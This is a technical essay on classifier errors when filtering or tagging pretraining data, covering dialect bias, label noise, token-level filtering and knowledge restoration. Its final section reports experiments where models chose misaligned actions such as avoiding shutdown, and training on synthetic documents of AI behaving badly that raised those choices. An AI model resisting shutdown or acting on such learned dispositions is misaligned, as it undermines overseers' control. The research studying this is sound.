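Loss masking probably also made the false alarms less harmful. When the classifier flags a benign token by mistake, the model can still use that token to predict later ones, whereas it learns nothing from a deleted document.

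### Text by and about minorities

Classifiers flag some benign documents because of the language they are written in or the people they describe. Toxicity filters are the best-known case. If the names of minority groups often appear in the training examples that people labelled as insulting, a toxicity classifier may treat the names themselves as a sign of insult. It can make the same mistake with a dialect.

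Two studies from 2021 found this kind of harm in language models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al.) tested several ways of reducing toxic output, including removing high-scoring documents from the training data. The methods lowered automatic toxicity scores but made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al.) found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations of African American English and of prompts that mentioned minority groups. It traced the problem to misleading correlations in the data used to train toxicity classifiers.

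More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed the filters described in 55 technical reports on language models and tested their effect on text about groups vulnerable to discrimination. The filters reduced harmful content but also made these groups rarer in the data. The study measured this change in the corpus, but not how much worse it makes a current model.

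An average false alarm rate can hide such a problem. Suppose 9,900 of the benign documents in the running example, or 1%, are in a minority dialect, and the classifier flags half of them. Those 4,950 documents are only a tenth of the 49,500 false alarms, so the overall rate can still be 5% while the dialect loses half its text. If the developers replace the deleted documents with a random sample of documents that passed the filter, most of the new text will be in the majority dialect. The model's average loss may even improve, as it did on general knowledge in the Wikipedia experiment.

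Raising the threshold may not fix this either. If the dialect documents score higher than many real insults, the filter will start letting insults through while it still deletes those documents. Developers would need to measure the false alarm rate separately for each dialect and group.

### Putting the text back

A false alarm is easier to reverse than a missed document, as long as the developers keep a copy of what they delete. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train removed text back into a filtered model at reasonable cost, without starting from scratch. They were discussing adding dual-use material, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, to a version of the model that only trusted users could access. They did not test this, but infer it from their experiment on delayed filtering, which does not show how well a model learns a subject from text that first appears late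 in training.

Shilov and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They continued training their biology-filtered Wikipedia model on an equal mix of biology and other text to test how well the filter resists an attacker, but a developer could restore text in the same way. The model matched the unfiltered model's biology loss after about 85 million biology tokens, fewer than the roughly 137 million in the original corpus. However, the researchers also cite evidence that text may work less well after pretraining than during it, and loss on Wikipedia articles does not measure whether the model can use the knowledge equally well.

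O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing whether adding actual false alarms back into training helps. For one of their models, they filtered the main phase's data with the keyword list alone, which removed many harmless scientific documents. In the final phase, they used the two-stage filter and replaced the documents it removed with ones that the list had flagged but the neural classifier had passed. This model scored 44.8% on MMLU, almost the same as the unfiltered model, while the model that used the list alone throughout scored 43.2%. This is what one would expect if adding the false alarms back helped, but the difference is small, and the two models' final phases also differed in which documents the filter removed.

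To restore the benign documents, the developers first have to find them among the deleted ones. In the running example, 84% of the deleted documents are benign, but restoring every deleted document would also bring back the 9,500 target documents. The developers can use a slower and more accurate classifier for this step, because it has to read only 59,000 documents instead of 1,000,000. With the error rates used earlier for the second classifier, they would recover 39,600 benign documents and let 190 target documents back in.

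The recovered text will still lack the documents that both classifiers wrongly reject. If a toxicity filter deletes harmless text in a minority dialect, a second classifier trained on the same labels will probably reject much of it too. Recovering that text may take new labels from people who know the dialect.

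## Mislabelled documents under tagging: what each tag comes to mean

Tagging deletes nothing, so developers have no benign text to restore. In the running example, the 49,500 false alarms stay in the corpus with a flag tag, and the 500 missed documents stay with a clean tag. The model learns from all of them, but it learns to associate them with the wrong tag. The effect on each tag depends on the share of text with that tag that is mislabelled, which is far larger for the flag tag.

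### The mixture behind each tag

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training data, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Suppose a model reads a flag tag at the start of a document and has to set a probability *s* that the document is target content. In the running example, 16.1% of flagged documents are target content, so the average penalty is

−0.161 ln *s* − 0.839 ln(1 − *s*)

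The average penalty is 3.87 if the model treats nearly every flag as correct and sets *s* to 99%, and 0.75 if it ignores the tag and sets *s* to the base rate of 1%. The penalty is lowest, at 0.44, when *s* is 16.1%, and training pushes *s* towards that value.

The same reasoning applies to the text itself. Let *T*(*x*) be the probability of a document *x* among target documents, and *B*(*x*) its probability among benign ones. If the classifier's errors are random within each class, the flagged target documents are a fair sample of all target documents, and the false alarms are a fair sample of all benign ones. A model with enough data and capacity then learns two mixtures:

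P(*x* | flag tag) = *u* *T*(*x*) + (1 − *u*) *B*(*x*)

P(*x* | clean tag) = *v* *T*(*x*) + (1 − *v*) *B*(*x*)

Both weights are quantities from earlier sections. One is the classifier's precision, *u* = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), and the other is the share of target content in a filtered corpus, *v* = *b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)). In the running example, *u* is 16.1% and *v* is 0.053%. The model would therefore write benign text about five times out of six after the flag tag, and target content about once in 1,900 documents after the clean tag.

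The flag tag is much more blurred than the clean tag because target content is rare. The odds that a document is target content start at 1 to 99. A flag tag multiplies them by *r* / *f*, or 19, which gives 19 to 99. A clean tag multiplies them by (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*), or 1/19, which gives 1 to 1,881. The two tags shift the odds by the same factor in opposite directions, but the odds start so low that a flagged document is still more likely not to be target content. At a base rate of 10%, the same classifier would produce flagged documents that are 68% target content and clean-tagged documents that are 0.6% target content.

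A flag tag that is wrong 84% of the time still provides a lot of information, since it raises the chance of target content from 1% to 16%. This is why a model that ignores the tag has a loss of 0.75 instead of 0.44 in the calculation above.

Developers can move the threshold to put fewer mislabelled documents under one tag, but this puts more under the other. The table uses the same bell-shaped score distributions as the threshold table in the previous section.

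| Recall | Target content behind the flag tag | Target content behind the clean tag |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29% | 0.10% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.053% |
| 99% | 5.6% | 0.012% |
| 99.9% | 2.3% | 0.002% |

Combining classifiers has a similar effect. Maini and colleagues kept the higher of two grades for each text, so either classifier could flag it alone. If the errors of two such classifiers are independent, the combined rates are

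*r* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) and *f* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

If 1% of documents are target content, a classifier with 80% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate would produce a flag tag whose documents are 21% target content and a clean tag whose documents are 0.21% target content. Adding a second classifier with the same error rates, and flagging any document that either one flags, would lower those shares to 14% and 0.04%, assuming the two classifiers' errors are independent.

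### Image generators with wrong labels

Researchers met the same problem earlier with image generators, which train on pictures labelled "cat" or "truck", some of them wrongly. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues, 2018) studied generators that learn by competing with a second network, which tries to tell their images from real ones. It showed that standard training on wrong labels teaches the generator the corrupted mixture of classes under each label, so it sometimes draws a truck when asked for a cat.

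*Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found the same for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. The paper describes the images behind each noisy label as a mixture of true classes, extending the formula above to more than two classes. The researchers then randomly changed a share of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained models on the altered set. The table gives the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), first for all images together and then as an average over the ten classes.

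| Wrong labels | Distance, all images together | Distance, class by class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 10.23 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 16.21 |
| 40% | 2.07 | 30.45 |

With 40% of the labels wrong, the images overall were almost as realistic as before, but the class-by-class distance had tripled. The damage appears almost entirely when someone uses a label to request a particular kind of image. Wrong tags on text should similarly make the tags less reliable while leaving the general quality of the model's writing nearly intact.

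The kind of error also matters. When Na and colleagues moved 40% of labels to a similar class instead of a random one, the class-by-class distance rose only to 15.18, presumably because the mislabelled images looked more like the correctly labelled ones.

The noise levels in these experiments don't carry over directly to a rare class. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are equally common, so even at 40% noise each label is right 60% of the time. In the running example, only 5% of all tags are wrong, a lower rate than any in the table, but the flag tag is right only 16% of the time. That is far worse than any label Na and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. The clean tag is right 99.95% of the time, which is close to having no noise.

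They also found that the mixture depends on the label's error rate in the early steps of generation, when the image is still mostly noise. In the late steps, the half-finished picture already shows its class, so the label makes little difference. By the same logic, a tag should mostly influence the opening words of a text, which is one reason a prompt full of target content can override a clean tag.

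### The clean tag and the filtered corpus

Suppose two teams use the same classifier with the same threshold on the same documents, and one filters while the other tags. The documents with a clean tag are exactly the 941,000 that the filter leaves in place. The tagging team's loss, apart from the loss on the tags themselves, is

0.941 × (average loss on clean-tagged documents) + 0.059 × (average loss on flagged documents)

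The filtering team minimises the average loss on only the clean-tagged documents. A tagged model that could fully minimise its loss on both the clean-tagged documents and the rest would therefore write, after a clean tag, exactly what an ideal filtered model writes. If each model wrote 4,096 documents, about two from each would be target content. This holds for systematic errors as well as random ones, since it depends only on which documents the classifier passed.

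In the ideal case, then, tagging does not reduce the effect of missed documents on ordinary output. The tagged model differs from the filtered one because it has also trained on 49,500 benign documents that the filter would have deleted, and on 9,500 target documents that the filter was meant to keep out.

Real models fall short of the ideal case for several reasons, one of which is limited training data. The filtered model has about 500 target documents to learn from and the tagged model has 10,000. Even if both drift into target content equally often, the tagged model will probably write it more competently.

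The model may also be slow to learn what the tag means, because using a single tag at the top of each document reduces the training penalty only slightly. By the calculation above, it lowers the penalty on a flagged document by about 0.31 on average, while the total penalty on a thousand-token document usually runs into the thousands.

Another reason is that the same weights produce the text for both tags, so what the model learns under one tag affects what it writes under the other. Studies of other labels suggest how. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with information such as each page's web address placed before its text, except at the end of training. This sped up pretraining by up to 33%, although the researchers ran each experiment only once. A clean tag might likewise help a model learn clean text faster than a filtered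 model does, though a two-value tag holds far less information than a web address.

A model trained with labels can also come to rely on them for information it would otherwise learn to infer from the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial languages generated from fixed sets of grammatical rules. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. With longer prompts they caught up, and then did better on downstream tasks. A tagged model and a filtered model could therefore behave differently on short prompts even if both had learned the same distribution of clean text. A tag with many errors might weaken this effect, because the model would still need to use the text itself to make good predictions.

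The methods also use compute differently. With a budget of 1,000,000 documents, the filtering team trains on 1,000,000 that passed the classifier, including repeats or replacements, while the tagging team trains on 941,000 that passed and 59,000 (5.9%) that were flagged. At 99.9% recall in the table above, the flagged share would be 43%. Most flagged text is benign and teaches the model useful things, so the loss on clean text should rise by less than it would if the flagged text taught the model nothing.

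Finally, the identity needs an explicit clean tag. Maini and colleagues put warnings in flagged text and left the rest unmarked, so the absence of a warning becomes a sign of clean text only gradually. Warnings fill about 5% of the positions in a flagged text, and about 36% of flagged texts have none in their first 20 tokens. In the running example, target content makes up 1% of all documents at the start, around 0.4% of those with no warning after 20 tokens, and 0.06% of those with none after 100, compared with 0.053% of documents with a clean tag. Because the absence of a warning carries no information at the start, this design needs a special decoding method to keep the model away from flagged text.

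Korbak and colleagues compared tagging and filtering, but their experiment does not test the identity. They tagged single sentences but filtered whole documents by average score, so the two methods left different text as clean. Models trained with tagging produced less toxic text than models trained with filtering, but followed a code style guide less closely. Mixed results are unsurprising given the difference in clean text.

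### When the model learns the classifier's rule

So far the errors have been random, but a typical classifier with a fixed threshold always gives the same document the same flag, so its errors are systematic. The weights *u* and *v* are still correct, since they only count documents, but the text in each mixture changes. The flag tag comes to mean the target content that the classifier correctly flags, plus the benign text that it wrongly flags. The clean tag comes to mean everything else, including any subtopic that the classifier always misses.

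If the classifier's errors are random, a model cannot predict which benign documents will have a flag tag, so the best it can do is learn the intended concept and allow for some noise. If the errors are consistent, the model can reduce its loss further by learning the classifier's rule instead, and nothing in the training data shows that the rule is wrong.

Maini and colleagues give examples of what such a rule might contain. One language model they tried as a classifier gave a grade of 4 out of 5 to a page about a student's robotic sunglasses. The page opened with a joke about the Earth ending in a ball of fire, and the model's stated reason was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller model gave a regional climate forecast a 3. The researchers ended up using neither model, but the pair of classifiers they chose also graded too many harmless texts above 0. A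 language model trained on flags like these could learn to treat jokes about the sun as a sign of danger.

In the previous section's dialect example, the classifier flags half of the harmless documents in a minority dialect. The dialect makes up 1% of the corpus, but 8.4% of the text behind the flag tag and 0.53% of the text behind the clean tag. The model would learn to associate the dialect with target content, and after a clean tag it would use the dialect about half as often as the corpus does. A filtered model would use the dialect just as rarely, but it would not have learned to associate it with insults.

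An evaluation that uses the same classifier as the tagging, like the one by Korbak and colleagues, will not reveal these errors. If the classifier consistently misses one kind of insult, that insult gets a clean tag in training and a good score in the evaluation.

A model trained on another model's labels doesn't always copy the errors in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford describe their automatic labels as systematically noisy, and they hoped their classifiers would learn the concept behind the labels instead of reproducing them exactly. To test this, they trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-weight model, used each one to label new text, and then trained a stronger classifier, built on a 224-million-weight model, on those labels. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one when the labels were for single tokens,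 but less accurate when they were for whole documents.

This experiment gives limited reassurance about tags. Rathi and Radford used a very simple classifier, partly to stop it from picking up misleading patterns. A language model in pretraining adjusts all its weights over billions of tokens, so it has much more capacity to learn an odd rule. Developers could test for this by hand-labelling documents to find some that the classifier got wrong. If the trained model gives the flag tag a high probability on the false alarms and a low one on the missed documents, it has learned the classifier's rule.

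### How likely the model thinks a flag is

Tags are tokens, so a model that reads them in training also learns to predict them. Let *p* be the true probability that a text is target content, given the words so far. If errors are random, target content gets a flag with probability *r* and benign content with probability *f*, so the model's predicted chance of a flag should be

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*p*

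In the running example, the predicted chance of a flag is *q* = 0.05 + 0.9*p*, where *p* is the true chance that the text is target content. This gives 5% for a text that is certainly benign, 41% for one with a 40% chance of being target content, and 95% for one that is certainly target content. Since *q* rises with *p*, sorting texts by either one gives the same order. This holds for any classifier whose recall exceeds its false alarm rate. If the two rates are equal, *q* is the same for every text and the tag is useless.

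The warnings that Maini and colleagues used take up only a twentieth of the positions in a flagged text. At the start of a text in the running example, the predicted chance that the next token is a warning therefore ranges from about 0.25% to 4.75%. The order is the same, so a decoding method that only compares candidates with each other can still work despite random errors.

Mislabelling causes more problems when a developer uses a fixed cut-off. A developer who wants to reject any text with more than a 1% chance of being target content might set the cut-off for the flag tag's probability at 1%. This would reject every text, because that probability is never below 5%. The correct cut-off is 5.9%. With 99% recall and 17% false alarms, a 50% cut-off would reject every text with more than about a 40% chance of being target content.

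Random errors also make the ranking harder to learn. They multiply the difference between any two texts by *r* − *f*, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as 1 / (*r* − *f*)². The running example requires about 1.2 times as many examples, while a classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false-alarm rate requires 25 times as many.

Systematic errors can change how texts rank, because the false alarm rate then differs between kinds of text. A harmless document in the minority dialect has a 50% chance of being flagged. It would rank above a standard-English text that has a 40% chance of being an insult and a 41% chance of being flagged.

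### Correcting for known error rates

If the developers know *r* and *f*, they can turn the model's prediction back into the quantity they want:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the running example, a 23% chance of a flag means a 20% chance of target content.

They can also separate the mixtures, since two equations are enough to find two unknowns. The running example gives

*B*(*x*) = 1.003 P(*x* | clean tag) − 0.003 P(*x* | flag tag)

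*T*(*x*) = 6.23 P(*x* | flag tag) − 5.23 P(*x* | clean tag)

The model's probabilities under the clean tag need almost no correction to match purely benign text. Recovering the target text is much harder, because that correction has large coefficients, which multiply any error in the probabilities by about six.

Developers could use the same numbers to search for missed documents. A typical target document should be about 300 times as probable after a flag tag as after a clean tag, while a benign document should be slightly less probable after a flag tag. Developers could compute this ratio for every document with a clean tag and review the documents with the highest ratios. They couldn't do this with a filtered model, because it has trained only on the documents the classifier kept. But the search would find only random misses. If the classifier misses a whole subtopic, documents on that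 subtopic always follow a clean tag, and the model learns to expect them there.

Developers need some reliable labels to estimate the error rates. Checking 500 flagged documents by hand would give the precision to within about three percentage points, and with it a good estimate of *f*. Recall is harder to estimate because only one in about 1,900 clean-tagged documents is target content, but the correction to *q* depends little on recall. If the true recall were 90% instead of 95%, the corrected probabilities would change by only about 6%, although the amount of target content tagged clean would double.

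Corrections of this kind have worked well for image generators. Thekumparampil and colleagues gave their generator correct labels, then randomly changed those labels at the known error rates before the competing network saw them. The generator's images could then match the mislabelled training data only if it produced the right class for each original label. On handwritten digits with 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels wrong, it produced the requested digit 99.4% of the time. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) also builds the error rates into training.

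Thekumparampil and colleagues also tried a more direct correction, inverting the error rates inside the loss. This became unstable under heavy noise and produced unusable images. For two tags, the inversion divides by *r* − *f*, so it fails in the same way as the two rates approach each other.

For diffusion models, Na and colleagues compared each training image with a weighted sum of the model's outputs for all the classes it might belong to. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, this reduced the class-by-class distance from 30.45 to 15.92. The result was similar (15.83) when they estimated the error rates from the noisy data instead of supplying them. However, the correction worsened the distance for all images together, from 2.07 to 2.43.

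The correction helped less with natural errors. Na and colleagues also tested it on a million clothing photographs from the web, only about 62% of which had correct labels. They estimated the error rates from 25,000 photographs that had both a noisy and a correct label, then measured how accurately a classifier trained on the generated images could sort real ones. The correction raised accuracy from 46.5% to 47.8%, compared with a rise from 47.2% to 62.3% on CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors. The datasets differ in many ways, but one would expect a smaller gain if some of the natural errors depended on the picture and not just on its class.

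Developers could train a language model with a similar method. For each flagged document, they would compute its probability after a "truly target" tag and after a "truly benign" tag, and train the model on the average of the two, weighted by *u* and 1 − *u*. This would take roughly twice the compute on flagged documents. The method also assumes that every benign document is equally likely to be flagged, which the dialect example contradicts.

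### Leaving uncertain text untagged

Developers can set two thresholds, put a flag tag on documents above the higher one and a clean tag on documents below the lower one, and leave the rest untagged. The 90% and 99% recall thresholds from the table give three groups.

| Group | Documents | Target content | Share that is target content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag tag | 31,100 | 9,000 | 29% |
| No tag | 144,800 | 900 | 0.6% |
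| Clean tag | 824,100 | 100 | 0.012% |

Both tags are purer than with a single threshold at 95% recall, where the figures were 16% and 0.053%. The model still learns from the uncertain documents, but they don't affect the meaning of either tag. Filtering has no equivalent, because a document is either in the corpus or not.

Leaving documents near the threshold untagged helps only if the classifier's mistakes tend to fall there. If errors are unrelated to the score, removing those tags doesn't change the share of mislabelled documents under each tag. Confident mistakes also keep their tags. A subtopic that should be flagged but always scores very low stays tagged as clean, and harmless dialect text that scores higher than many real insults stays flagged.

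The method also needs a separate clean tag. In Maini and colleagues' design, unmarked text counts as clean, so leaving uncertain documents unmarked would put them back in the clean group. Developers also have to make sure the clean tag is present whenever the model is in use. Without it, the model may write text like the untagged training documents, which in this example contain about 50 times as much target content as the clean-tagged ones.

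### Small amounts of noise

Some experiments have found that a few wrong labels do no harm, or even help. *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that image generators produced better and more varied images after training with slightly corrupted labels or captions. This need not conflict with the CIFAR-10 results, which did not cover noise levels below 20%. But more variety could also be a drawback for a clean tag, since some of it could be target content.

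Chen, Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit in image-recognition models (*Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, 2023). They corrupted up to 30% of the labels or captions in two large image collections, trained models on them, and tested the models on new tasks. Noise of 5% or 10% slightly improved performance when a task's training and test images were of the same kind. When the test images were of a different kind, such as sketches instead of photographs, any noise made performance worse, and more noise made it worse still.

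They attribute both results to changes in the model's internal features, so wrong tags could in principle affect a language model's general abilities too. The effect is probably much weaker for tags, because these image models learned to predict only labels and captions, whereas a language model trained on tagged documents spends nearly all its training predicting ordinary words.

No published experiment seems to compare tagging and filtering at different error rates. Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, but only for filtering. Maini and colleagues varied the number of warnings in each flagged text, but not how many of the flags were correct. Shilov and colleagues' bilingual corpus would suit such a test, because they know the true language of every story. Researchers could tag the flagged Spanish stories instead of deleting them and count how often the model writes in Spanish after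 a clean tag. If the identity holds in practice, this count should match a filtered model's count at every level of recall.

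## Labelling documents, sentences or tokens

In the running example, every document is either wholly target content or wholly benign. Many real documents contain both, and either label is partly wrong when applied to the whole document.

A 1,000-word news article about a laboratory accident might include 40 words describing how the laboratory grew a virus. If the classifier flags the article, filtering deletes 960 benign words to remove those 40. If the classifier passes it, the 40 words stay in the corpus. Tagging keeps the article either way, but one tag covers both kinds of text. If the article is tagged as flagged, the model learns that flagged text is mostly ordinary news. If it is tagged as clean, the model learns that ordinary news sometimes includes laboratory methods.

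Short target passages in benign documents can add up to more target content than the documents the classifier misses. If every document in the running example has 1,000 words and one in ten benign documents contains a 40-word target passage, the classifier passes 94,050 benign documents with such a passage. Together these contain about 3.8 million words of target content, while the 500 target documents it misses contain only 500,000 words. Recall is then 95% by documents but about 69% by words, and the share of target content in text tagged clean rises from 0.053% to 0.45%.

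If an English page quotes a French saying, a classifier that sorts whole pages by language would correctly label the page English and leave the French in the training data. Such fragments can teach a model something, as GPT-2's basic French showed.

Mixed documents are also common. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, about 40% of documents contained some medical tokens but were no more than 10% medical, according to their token classifier. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) scored each sentence of Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Only 16% of the tokens were in sentences that scored above 99% for toxicity, while 46% were in sentences that scored below 0.01%.

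### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford compared document filtering and token filtering at a range of thresholds, using models with 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medical papers, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology papers. Token filtering therefore kept out as much medical knowledge while doing less damage to knowledge of biology.

The document classifier had a higher test F1 than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89), but the two scores measure different things. A correctly flagged document counts as a complete success even if half of its tokens are not medical, so the document score does not reflect the benign text that the filter deletes along with the medical text.

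In the news article, a token classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 38 of the 40 target words and wrongly flag about 48 of the 960 benign ones. The false alarms still outnumber the correct flags, but the article loses 5% of its benign text instead of all of it.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar advantage in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The method ranks all tokens in the dataset by how much they seem to endanger safety and excludes the highest-ranked share from training. Because the ranking covers the whole dataset, one example can lose most of its tokens while another loses none. Excluding tokens this way balanced safety and usefulness better than dropping whole examples.

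One way to remove a token is loss masking, in which the model still reads the 40 target words but does not learn to predict them. Gradients from later words pass back through the model's internal representation of the target passage, so the model can learn what the passage means as far as that helps it predict the rest of the article.

Wang and colleagues treat this as an advantage. They continued training a model with about a billion weights on a mixture that included the Reddit text, masking the loss on sentences that were possibly or definitely toxic. A simple classifier could tell toxic comments from harmless ones more accurately from this model's internal activity than from that of a model trained on the same text without masking. The masked model also wrote less toxic text. In another experiment, models trained on documents about fictitious entities could answer questions about them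 without writing their names. This is useful if the goal is to control what a model writes, but it is a failure if the goal is to keep the model from having the knowledge at all.

The other variant replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. The model can then learn the position and length of the removed text, but not its content. It still reads the surrounding text, so if the next sentence in the article gives the number of days the virus took to grow, the model sees that number unless the classifier flags it too. The placeholders also make the context less coherent, and a false alarm removes benign text.

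Replacing tokens seems to keep out more knowledge than masking their loss. When Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers to restore medical knowledge, the model with replaced tokens needed about four times as many tokens as the one with masked loss. Masking still had a large effect. The masked model's answer to the botulism question gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

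False alarms do more harm under a harsher method. Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for giving flagged tokens a high probability. They penalised only sentences that scored above 99%, because including less certain ones slightly harmed the model. Even with this limit, the penalised model predicted harmless Reddit text less well than the masked one, with a perplexity of 17.9 against 17.1 (higher means worse prediction).

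If developers can label only whole documents, they could treat mixed ones as uncertain under the method of Shilov and colleagues, which trains a model with removable parameters. The method lets text with an uncertain label train the whole model. In the bilingual experiment, Spanish stories in the uncertain group still mostly updated the removable parameters. Mixed documents might do the same, but the experiment did not test this because each story was in a single language.

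### Token classifiers from coarse labels

Token filtering needs a classifier that can judge single tokens, and nobody can label millions of them by hand. Rathi and Radford instead labelled tokens using features, which are patterns of activity inside another language model that tend to correspond to recognisable subjects. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

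The available models may lack suitable features for some subjects, so the researchers tried a cruder method. A language model labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token was given the label of the document or sentence containing it. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens. They also made slightly weaker filters, and this filtering gap grew with model size.

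Over many documents, a classifier can learn to tell medical tokens from others even when many of the token labels are wrong. A word like "catheter" occurs mostly in medical documents, while "the" occurs in medical and non-medical documents alike, so its label carries little information.

The number of examples may also explain why token classifiers became more accurate than the labels they learned from in the earlier weak-label experiment, while document classifiers did not. The full training set had 8.2 million labelled tokens but only 128,000 documents. Random labelling mistakes average out better over more examples, though consistent ones do not.

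These results may depend on the subject. Medicine is easier to recognise from single words than a subject like manipulation, because it has a large vocabulary that ordinary text rarely uses.

### Tags on sentences

Korbak and colleagues found that tagging worked substantially better when they placed tags before individual sentences or lines of code instead of whole documents. The news article illustrates a possible reason. Suppose it has 50 sentences of 20 words each, and the target passage is 40 words long and runs across three of them. If the sentences are labelled correctly, the "bad" tags cover 60 words, two-thirds of which are target content, and the "good" tags cover no target content. If the whole article gets a single "bad" tag, only 4% of the words it covers are target content.

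Their filter can delete a lot of benign text because it averages sentence scores over each document. The cut-off for toxicity was about 0.08%. If one sentence in a 50-sentence document has a 5% chance of being toxic and the rest score zero, the average is 0.1% and the filter removes the whole document. Some of tagging's advantage over filtering in their experiment may therefore come from labelling smaller units of text.

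Labelling smaller units gives each document more chances to be wrongly flagged. If each sentence has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a fully benign article of 50 sentences has a 92% chance of at least one "bad" tag. The model would learn that any ordinary article may turn "bad" partway through, which is one reason to block that tag during generation.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes another way to stop a model from writing a tag. During training, the researchers masked the loss on the tag itself, so the model learned how text changes after the tag but not when to produce it. After further training on risky advice, this model behaved much more safely in ordinary use than an otherwise identical one trained without the mask, though the researchers could not explain why. Masking would not suit the warning tokens of Maini and colleagues,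 because their decoding method relies on the model predicting the tag.

Whether a sentence is target content can also depend on its context. "Keep it at 37 degrees overnight" could come from a yoghurt recipe or from instructions for growing a pathogen. On its own, an insult that a reporter quotes to condemn it looks the same as the writer's own insult. Korbak and colleagues scored Python code for style line by line, but whether a line breaks the style guide can depend on the lines before it.

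Developers can reduce these errors by giving the classifier more text than it has to label. Rathi and Radford labelled single tokens with a classifier that used the text on both sides, so it could distinguish a virus in a patient from one in a computer. The toxicity detector that Korbak and colleagues used was trained on short comments, so they gave it one sentence at a time, and it could not use the surrounding text to recognise the reporter's quotation. More context doesn't settle what to do about sentences that are harmless individually but useful to an attacker in combination. Flagging one of them might make the rest useless, or the model might infer its content from the others.

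### Target content spread thinly

Small units matter most when target content is scattered through ordinary text. Suppose that it comes in 40-word passages, placed at random in documents of 1,000 words. If target content makes up a share *s* of all words, the share of documents with at least one passage is about

1 − *e*^(−25*s*)

| Share of words that are target content | Share of documents with at least one passage |
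|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 4% | 63% |
| 10% | 92% |

When 4% of tokens are target content, a perfect document filter would have to delete nearly two-thirds of the corpus to remove all of it, while a perfect token filter would delete only the 4%.

Knowledge of human psychology is a difficult case. A developer might want to limit it to make a model worse at manipulating people, but it appears in novels, reviews, advice columns and court reports. Suppose it makes up 20% of the text, in units that the classifier can label separately. With the running example's error rates, 83% of the flags would be correct. But out of a million units, the classifier would miss 10,000, which is as many as all the target units in the running example and 1.3% of the text that passed.

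The boundary is also vague. Rathi and Radford counted neurology as medicine but not psychology or mental illness, so a passage on how a stroke changes someone's mood could be labelled either way. If careful readers disagree about such passages, a more accurate classifier won't resolve the disagreement, and its measured recall will depend on whose labels the developers use.

Even with perfect labels, filtering would leave indirect evidence of what it removed. A model can learn about jealousy from a novel that never explains it, because knowing how jealous people act helps predict what a jealous character will say next. Deleting every sentence that states a psychological fact would leave the dialogue, and removing the dialogue too would eliminate most writing about people.

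Text about AI systems raises similar problems, and *Alignment Pretraining* tested a filter for it. Some terms were enough on their own to remove a document, including the names of AI companies, fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and technical words such as "transformer". The filter also removed any document containing both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills" or "dangerous", even if far apart. Long documents are more likely to match a rule like this by chance.

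The filter caught all 230 labelled documents about misaligned AI and similar conflicts. But the researchers had designed the word list to catch them, so this result is little evidence of recall on new text. Even if the filter had caught all of 230 new documents, its true miss rate could still be just over 1%.

The researchers accepted low precision in return. The filter removed many documents on biology and ecology. It also removed an advertisement for a free networking course and a whole podcast transcript that contained a remark about "genocidal conflict" with another intelligent species.

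They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered text. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The models answered questions that offered one acceptable and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, first on questions whose scenarios matched the synthetic documents and then on questions whose scenarios did not.

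| Training text | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |

Filtering helped, but the filtered model still chose the misaligned action fairly often. It may have learned to do so from documents that the filter missed, or from text about people, who also seek power and resist being replaced. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers trained only one model in each condition.

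The false alarms did little visible harm. After all the models received the same further training as assistants, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven general tests and the unfiltered model averaged 49%. The model trained with documents about well-behaved AI averaged 45%.

Adding those documents reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering did. Doing both gave only marginal further gains, which largely disappeared after the assistant training. Adding text also avoids the mixed-document problem, because it needs no classifier to sort the existing corpus. But it doesn't help when the goal is for the model to lack certain knowledge. Many of the added documents describe an AI system considering a misaligned action before rejecting it, so training on them exposes the model to more text about such actions.

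## Which errors matter for knowledge absence

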